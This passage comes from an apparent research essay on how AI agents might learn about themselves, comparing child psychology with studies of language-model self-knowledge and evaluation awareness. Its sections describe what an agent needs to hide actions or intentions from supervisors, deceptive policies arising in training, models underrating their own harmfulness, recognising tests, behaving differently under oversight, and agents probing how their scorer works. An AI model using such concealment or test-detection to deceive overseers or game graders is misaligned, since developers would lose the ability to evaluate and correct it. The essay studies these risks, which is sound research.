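- They detect their own states first and use this ability to understand others.
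- They understand others first and turn the same ability on themselves.

He defends the last. He allows that people have direct knowledge of what they see, feel and imagine, but argues that they work out what they believe or intend by interpreting themselves, quickly and without noticing. His evidence includes cases in which people confidently give false explanations of their own behaviour. He thinks the evidence from child development can't settle the question.

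Neither account fully explains Sobel's results. Direct access could explain why younger children do better on questions about themselves, but not why older children do worse. A shared theory, in its simplest form, predicts no difference at either age. Sobel suggests that a young child may have some early access to her own knowledge. He thinks that once she understands that seeing the candles changed her belief, the question about herself becomes a test of memory, and what she now knows interferes with her recall. He also cites Paul Harris and colleagues, who found that two- and three-year-olds say "I don't know" more readily than they tell someone else "you don't know".

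The psychologist Victoria Southgate has proposed nearly the opposite order for infancy. As Sobel presents her view, infants register what other people attend to before they have a clear sense of themselves. The sense of self that develops later makes their own perspective stand out more. If she is right, human development offers no model for an agent that first learns about itself and later discovers people.

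The two accounts make different predictions about an agent that learns like a person. Suppose the kitchen robot expected a tin to contain biscuits but found thread. If it used the same theory to understand its own mind and its owner's, it could not represent its earlier expectation as a mistaken belief until it could represent its owner's expectations that way too. It would still know how far its arm reaches and which actions bring reward, because knowing these things does not require the concept of a belief.

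But engineers can save the robot's prediction from a minute ago and let the robot read it, which would give it better access to its past expectations than a three-year-old has. The agent that Haber and colleagues built already estimated its own prediction errors without any model of other minds. Developers can therefore learn little from the human debate about what a machine with access to its own records would know. The debate is more relevant to a machine that has to interpret itself from its behaviour.

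### What it takes to hide something

The order in which an agent learns things matters most for safety when the agent could use self-knowledge against its supervisors. Only some of these harmful uses require a model of other minds.

| What the agent does | What it has to represent | Does it need a model of other minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays away from a place where it loses points | How much reward to expect there | No |
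| Breaks a rule only when the hall light is off | The link between the light and the penalty | No |
| Takes something where a particular observer can't see it | What that observer can see or knows | A simple one |
| Makes an observer expect something other than what it intends | What the observer will conclude from its behaviour | Yes, one that includes mistaken beliefs |

Cognition and Culture's *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* cites substantial evidence that monkeys and apes keep track of whether a rival or human experimenter knows where food is, or knows that the animal is trying to steal it. There is some evidence that great apes can also track false beliefs, but none that monkeys can. An animal can therefore conceal a theft using a fairly simple model of another mind, one that represents what the other knows and doesn't know, but not what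 it wrongly believes.

The monkeys also complicate the idea that self-knowledge comes first. When they steal, they can take account of what others know about the theft, yet monkeys in Gallup's review did not learn to recognise themselves in a mirror. An agent might likewise become good at avoiding notice without any explicit idea of what it is.

A sceptic could argue that a monkey may have learned only that taking food in front of open eyes leads to trouble, just as the robot on the carpet learned about the light. Researchers try to rule out this explanation by testing animals in new situations, where a familiar cue is missing but the other individual still can or can't know what is happening.

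An intention is harder to hide than an action, because an observer has to infer it. Suppose the robot wants to enter a pantry that its owner has forbidden. It can hide the action by waiting until she is out, which requires only a cue that she has gone. To hide its intention while she is watching, it might carry a tray toward the pantry so that she thinks it is tidying up. To choose this plan the first time, it has to predict what she will conclude from the tray.

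Long training could produce the same behaviour without that understanding. If robots that happened to be carrying trays got into the pantry more often and were rewarded for it, learning could strengthen the habit. The evolution strategies that Langlois and Everitt tested arrived at a deceptive policy this way, through selection over many trials. Such a habit would probably fail with a new observer who knows that the trays belong in another room. An agent with a model of the observer could change its plan before she caught it, so developers would see fewer failed attempts to learn from.

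### How a child differs from a machine

Children are a poor guide to how long an agent might know itself before it understands others, because they are born with social drives. Infants seek out faces and voices, and adults respond to them all day. An artificial agent may have no such drives, and Byrnes expects that brain-like AGI would lack them unless developers worked out how to build them in. Estimates based on children would then be too short for a machine that takes no special interest in people. The isolated chimpanzees don't fill this gap, because they had social drives, which a household robot might lack even with plenty of company.

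Infants may also have a head start in learning about their own bodies. Newborns look longer at a video of a brush stroking an infant's face when another brush is stroking the same place on their own face. Evolution may have prepared them to make this match, or they may have learned something about touch before birth. A machine that starts from random outputs would have to learn all of this, which would delay its self-knowledge. The delay might be short if the machine had a physics simulator, as the four-legged robot did.

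A child keeps one body, which changes slowly. The legs that move when she kicks today will also move when she kicks tomorrow, and she feels and sees them move at almost the same moment. A software agent may control a camera in one building and an arm in another, with a delay that varies from minute to minute, and its developers may replace its tools overnight. Perfect contingency between its commands and what it senses would therefore be a less reliable sign of what belongs to it. If several copies of the agent share the same memory, there may be no single answer to which body is its own.

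Children are not reset the way an AI system can be. A child remembers yesterday's test, and the people who gave it are still there the next day. School exams are perhaps the closest thing in childhood to an evaluation of an AI system, but teachers announce them and explain what they are for. Studies of children therefore can't show how a learner would discover resets or unannounced tests by itself, or whether it would need to understand its makers before it could understand the resets and tests.

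## What experience adds when a language model learns by acting

Unlike a child, a language model has usually read about unannounced tests before it takes one. Developers now also train such models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as repairing software, and some give them notes that carry over from one task to the next. These models therefore learn about themselves from both text and experience. Since they have already read about how developers generally build and test AI, the question is what more they learn from their own actions.

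A model can describe itself correctly by repeating what people wrote about similar systems. To check whether an answer is specific to the model that gave it, researchers can ask the model about AI assistants in general or ask other models the same question. They can also show the model's record to an outside observer. If the observer predicts the model's behavior as well as the model predicts its own, the record contains the knowledge and the model has no special access to it.

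### Describing a habit that nobody named

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. The models could then describe the behaviour themselves. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code could describe its code as insecure.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the three main experiments on open models. One model learned to choose risky lotteries, such as a 50% chance of a large prize over a smaller certain one. Another learned to write code with security flaws. The third played a game in which it had to get the other player to say a secret word without saying it first or giving away its aim. They then asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The answers matched the trained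 behaviour 100% of the time for lotteries and 82% for code. For the game, they matched 72% of the time with one secret word and 68% with another.

Results were similar, though somewhat lower for the secret words, when the researchers trained only a tiny set of added weights in one layer. Adding a single fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity also worked, without any change to the weights.

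Because the mechanism is so simple, the model may be reporting its preference without having observed anything about its own choices. A pattern that makes everything to do with risk more likely would lead it both to pick the risky lottery and to answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, though the answer would still depend on the training it describes. Asking the model what a typical person or a different AI prefers would help test this explanation, because a general push towards risk should change those answers too. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the patterns for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and that each had little effect in the other's setting. They suggest that the models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" and have no unified awareness of themselves.

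A model's description of itself can also change when its behaviour changes again. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Either kind of data can make a model harmful in unrelated areas. The researchers then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the models' replies to provocative questions and asked the models to rate themselves from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful).

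| Average over three model sizes | Harmfulness of replies | Model's rating of itself |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The two measures put the 15 versions of the models in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can get informative signals about a model's safety by asking it. But in the table, the models retrained on correct trivia rated themselves as much less harmful than those trained on insecure code, even though their replies were slightly more harmful, so a developer who relied on the ratings would have released the more harmful models.

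In most of this work, people or other programs wrote the training examples. The models did not choose an action and see what followed, except perhaps in the word game. The experiments show that training can give a model some knowledge of its new habits, but they are weaker evidence of what it would learn from the consequences of its own actions.

### Predicting one's own answers

An older paper, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a model has information about itself that an observer lacks. Models had to predict a property of an answer they had not yet given, without writing out any reasoning. For example, they predicted the answer's second character, or whether they would choose the option that makes more money.

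Before training, the models predicted their own answers about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common one. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new sets of questions. They also trained a second model on the same kind of records, so both had the same information about the first model's past answers. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more records did not close the gap.

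The researchers next changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that, before it produces a word, the model starts to work out its answer and then identifies the property it was asked about. If so, the model is doing what a person does who finds out which animal comes to mind first by thinking of an animal, rather than recalling past behaviour. This would explain why the method failed for long answers, which a model cannot work out in one step. For example, the models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether their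 film review would be positive.

The advantage also disappeared for a habit that matters more in practice, giving up an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama correctly predicted its own behavior 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's 76.5% of the time. The training also did not produce consistent gains on most of the Situational Awareness Dataset.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another objection. A model may have difficulty imitating another that had different training data or learns in a different way. GPT-4o's failure to predict Llama would then result from these differences, and a model more similar to Llama might have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself.

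### Asking about behaviour across many situations

Developers usually want to know how often a model will do something across many situations, and the later evidence on whether models can predict this is discouraging. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models and settings on nine sets of tasks. In one set, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each of many academic subjects, then asked the model to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behaviour and 0 means the two are unrelated.

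| What the predictor received | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 for an outside model with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

Asking the models about themselves did not help, although giving them more information did. When the models saw the exact questions, the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched the target model's behaviour better (0.35) than the target model's own predictions did. The average measured behaviour of the other models matched it better still (0.53).

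Similar behavior across models does not explain this. On tasks that required an agent to follow a company's policy while using tools, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. There was plenty for a model to know about itself, but the models showed little of this self-knowledge. The newest models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better, although the results don't rule out a small improvement.

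When the question named the model, the main effect was that models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic AI agent. Blandfort and Pawar think the models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text and apply it to themselves. This explanation matches what the text view would predict for a model trained on text about other systems, and it means that ordinary training had added little that these models could report.

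They also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to make narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed the behaviour they were learning to predict, so their predictions partly described how they used to behave. The same might happen to an agent that learns over its lifetime.

These results fit with the earlier ones if what a model can report depends on the size and kind of the fact. A model may be able to report a large change that affects nearly everything it says, such as a new taste for risk, and to work out a short answer before giving it. But to report a rate across many situations, the model would need to have kept count, because, as Blandfort and Pawar point out, no single computation inside it contains the rate.

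### Learning from reward and from examples

Most of the models in these experiments were fine-tuned on examples. Learning from reward might teach a model more about itself, because it has to find out which of its actions earn reward. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, expected this but found the opposite.

Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B were trained to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, but neither was told that these were banned. One learned from recipes in which a program had replaced the five ingredients. The other wrote its own recipes and was rewarded more for leaving out more of the five. Both came to avoid all five in about 90% of dishes, compared with 4% before training. When asked to list ingredients it would avoid but a traditional chef would use, the version that learned from examples named an average of 0.16 of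 the five, and the one that learned from reward named 0.07. Before this training, the model named 0.48, although it had no such habit.

The likely reason is that the reward penalised the words wherever they appeared, which made it hard for the model that learned from reward to name the ingredients even to say that it avoided them. When asked what a professional chef would use, it also mentioned them for only 14% of dishes, down from 93%. The test of self-knowledge therefore requires the same words the model learned to avoid, and a rule that didn't involve particular words might give a different result.

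Agarwal tried to fix this by rewarding the model for leaving out the banned ingredients when it spoke for itself and including them when it spoke about a chef. This would have required the model to represent whether it was speaking as itself. The model didn't learn the distinction and went back to using the ingredients nearly everywhere. Adding 20 examples of the correct self-description to the other version's training didn't help that version report the rule either.

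Other evidence suggests that training does give a model one kind of self-recognition. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how confidently models predict the next word while reading different texts. Five fine-tuned models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and each was more confident when reading its own answers than any other model's. The effect grew with model size and was essentially absent in the smallest models tested.

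Developers have published OLMo 3 at several stages of training, so the researchers could see when this begins. They found almost no effect after pretraining. It appeared after fine-tuning on example conversations, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the effect to text elsewhere, and reinforcement learning then widened it. The first two of these stages don't require a model to learn from its own output, so acting strengthened the recognition but wasn't necessary for it.

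Part of the explanation is that a model's own words usually fit its predictions, which makes them less surprising than other text. Infants may recognise their own legs on a screen by a similar match. G. and Lindsey found that models can also say, when asked, whether somebody else wrote the beginning of their reply, but by a different mechanism. A model could therefore react to its own words without being able to report that they are its own.

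### Recognising tests during training

Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks gives a model a lot of experience of being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that recognition of tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental run of such training. This result is among the most direct evidence available that evaluation awareness can grow while a model learns by acting.

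If a model says more often after training that it is being tested, that doesn't show what it learned. The training may have taught it new signs of a test, made it more likely to mention something it could already recognise, or made it suspicious in general. The last possibility is easy to check by measuring how often the model says this in both tests and ordinary jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that it does so in 20.6% of tests and only 2% of ordinary jobs. Its remark then multiplies the odds that it is in a test by about 10. If the rate in ordinary jobs is also about 20.6%, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the model has become more suspicious without becoming any better at telling the two apart.

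Reinforcement learning does not always raise evaluation awareness. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) prepared a version of the open model Kimi K2.6 and briefly trained it with reinforcement learning on office-type tasks. They found almost no evaluation awareness before or after this training, both when they asked the model and when they checked whether it raised the subject itself. They did find that reinforcement learning can enlarge an existing difference between how a model behaves with and without oversight. A model can know that it is being monitored without believing that it is being tested, since companies monitor real work too, so researchers who measure only one may miss the other.

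Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also cite work from 2026 on "metagaming", in which models reason about how a task is rewarded, graded or overseen. A similar interest in grading appeared in a July 2026 incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how their scorer worked.

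This is knowledge of reward and its causes, which goes beyond the cues that the robot on the carpet used. An agent that wants to understand its scorer already has the idea that something produces its score. But METR had to infer the motive, and one incident can't show where the idea came from. Long practice on scored tasks could have taught the agents that understanding the scorer is useful, but they could also have picked up the idea from their training text, in which people discuss scorers at length.

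### Agents that learn from their own runs

An agent can also learn what it is able to do, and researchers have trained agents to use this knowledge. In *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had an agent try each step of a household task, such as putting a clean egg in a microwave, in a text-based simulation, and compared its choice with the correct one. They marked the step as easy if the agent was right, and as needing thought if it was wrong but corrected itself on a second attempt. If it failed twice, they marked the step as needing outside help and supplied a relevant tip. They then trained the agent on these marked steps to signal for itself when to stop and think or ask for a tip.

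With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trained agent completed 84% of the tasks and received tips on 15% of its actions. The best competing method that supplied knowledge for every action completed 78%. A smaller model trained the same way asked for tips on 26% of its actions. Neither agent could have learned from general text about language models which steps it would get wrong. However, the researchers had to supply the correct actions during training, and their main results measure completed tasks, so an agent could do well even if many of its requests for help were unnecessary.

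*KnowRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning for a related purpose, rewarding a model for judging accurately and consistently what it knows and doesn't know. In both cases the researchers chose what the agent should learn about itself and trained it to learn that, so neither method tests whether an agent would learn it from ordinary work.

The knowledge may also end up outside the agent. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, trained agents to operate office, email and scientific programs without human examples. The agent explored a program and practised on generated tasks. After each round, a separate evaluator measured how often the agent succeeded, and a task generator used the results to make mastered tasks harder and split failed ones into smaller steps. The agent's success rate rose by 3 to 29 percentage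 points, depending on the program.

These agents learned things about their settings that their earlier training had not taught them. Program updates, a different operating system or a lower screen resolution reduced performance by up to 51% in relative terms, and further practice recovered some of the loss. But the evaluator and the task generator kept the up-to-date estimate of the agent's abilities, while the agent only had to attempt the next task. That estimate would not carry over if someone moved the agent's weights into another system.

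An agent with frozen weights could keep such an estimate itself, in its notes. *Continual Learning Exam* lists five kinds of knowledge that its agents can carry from one assignment to the next: tools and skills, earlier data, strategies, the user's preferences, and the rules of a profession. A note such as "check the totals before submitting" may reflect a weakness of the agent that wrote it. But the benchmark grades only the finished work, so an agent that knew its weaknesses could get the same score as one that merely followed good rules.

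A small addition would measure the difference. Before each assignment, the agent would state its probability of passing. Researchers would then check whether it gave higher probabilities to the assignments it went on to pass, and whether its forecasts improved as its notes accumulated. They would also give the notes to a different model and ask it for the same forecasts. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest the other model might forecast better. Blandfort and Pawar still think an agent that can look up its own record could make accurate statements about itself without special access to its inner workings. Accurate statements of this kind would be enough for many practical purposes.

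Even this would cover only abilities. No published study appears to follow an agent with a long memory and examine what it has worked out about its resets, its updates or the timing of its tests. The household robot that remembers six visits from inspectors is still hypothetical, as is a language model with similar memories.

### Separating reading from experience

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues write that pretraining text is full of accounts of evaluation, logging and monitoring, and that training tasks contain clues of their own, including the available tools and the style of the instructions. An agent that concludes it is in a test may have used the clues, the accounts or both, so researchers can't tell from its behaviour what experience alone would have taught it.

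To separate what an agent learns from experience from what it learns by reading, researchers could test it on facts that no document contains. After pretraining, they would randomly set several details of each agent's work. Its notes might disappear after every fifth job or every eighth. Its score might depend on speed or on tidiness, and one of two tools might fail after long use. After the agent had worked under these conditions, the researchers would ask it which ones applied. They would never reward correct answers, because that would teach the agent the answers directly.

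Half the agents would start from a model trained on ordinary text and half from one trained without text about AI. Each half would divide into three groups:

| Starting model | No experience | Reads another agent's record | Acts and learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary text | A | B | C |
| Trained without text about AI | D | E | F |

The agent whose record the middle groups read would have worked under the same arrangement, and they would know this. With two equally likely answers to each question, groups A and D should score about 50%. A higher score would mean that the questions had given something away. The other groups allow three comparisons:

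- C − B is what acting adds to reading a record of the same events.
- F − D is what experience teaches an agent that has read nothing about AI.
- (C − A) − (F − D) is how much more an agent learns from experience when it has read about AI.

Suppose C scored 90% and F scored 60%. Experience would then add 40 points with text about AI and 10 without it. The 30-point difference would come from reading, which helps the agent make sense of its experience. If F scored 88% instead, text about AI would hardly matter for facts of this kind. The effect of reading might well differ between facts. An agent could learn which tool fails without any concept of a test, as the robots learned about their motors, but it might need that concept to understand why its notes disappear.

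The researchers should therefore also ask the agents in group F to explain what they had noticed. An agent that knew its notes vanished after every fifth job might suppose that a colleague was tidying up. Another might suggest that somebody was resetting it to compare its attempts. This second agent would have worked out part of its training regime, and something about its makers, from experience and general knowledge of people.

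The model's general knowledge of society limits the experiment's design. Removing text about AI still leaves text about school exams, driving tests and factory inspections, and an agent could apply what it learned from any of these to its own situation. Removing that text as well would take away much of what the model knows about society, and might leave it unable to understand the questions. The experiment can measure what reading about AI contributes, but it can't produce a learner without social knowledge. To study such a learner, researchers would have to start with an agent that has no language and find a way to test it without asking questions.

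The two starting models would also need to be equally capable. A filter that removes text about AI may also remove some text about programming and statistics, and group F might then do badly because it reasons poorly. Giving all the agents similar puzzles about an unfamiliar machine would show whether this had happened. Tice and colleagues have already trained a suitable pair, but those models may be too weak for long tasks, so a first trial would need short jobs and simple facts.
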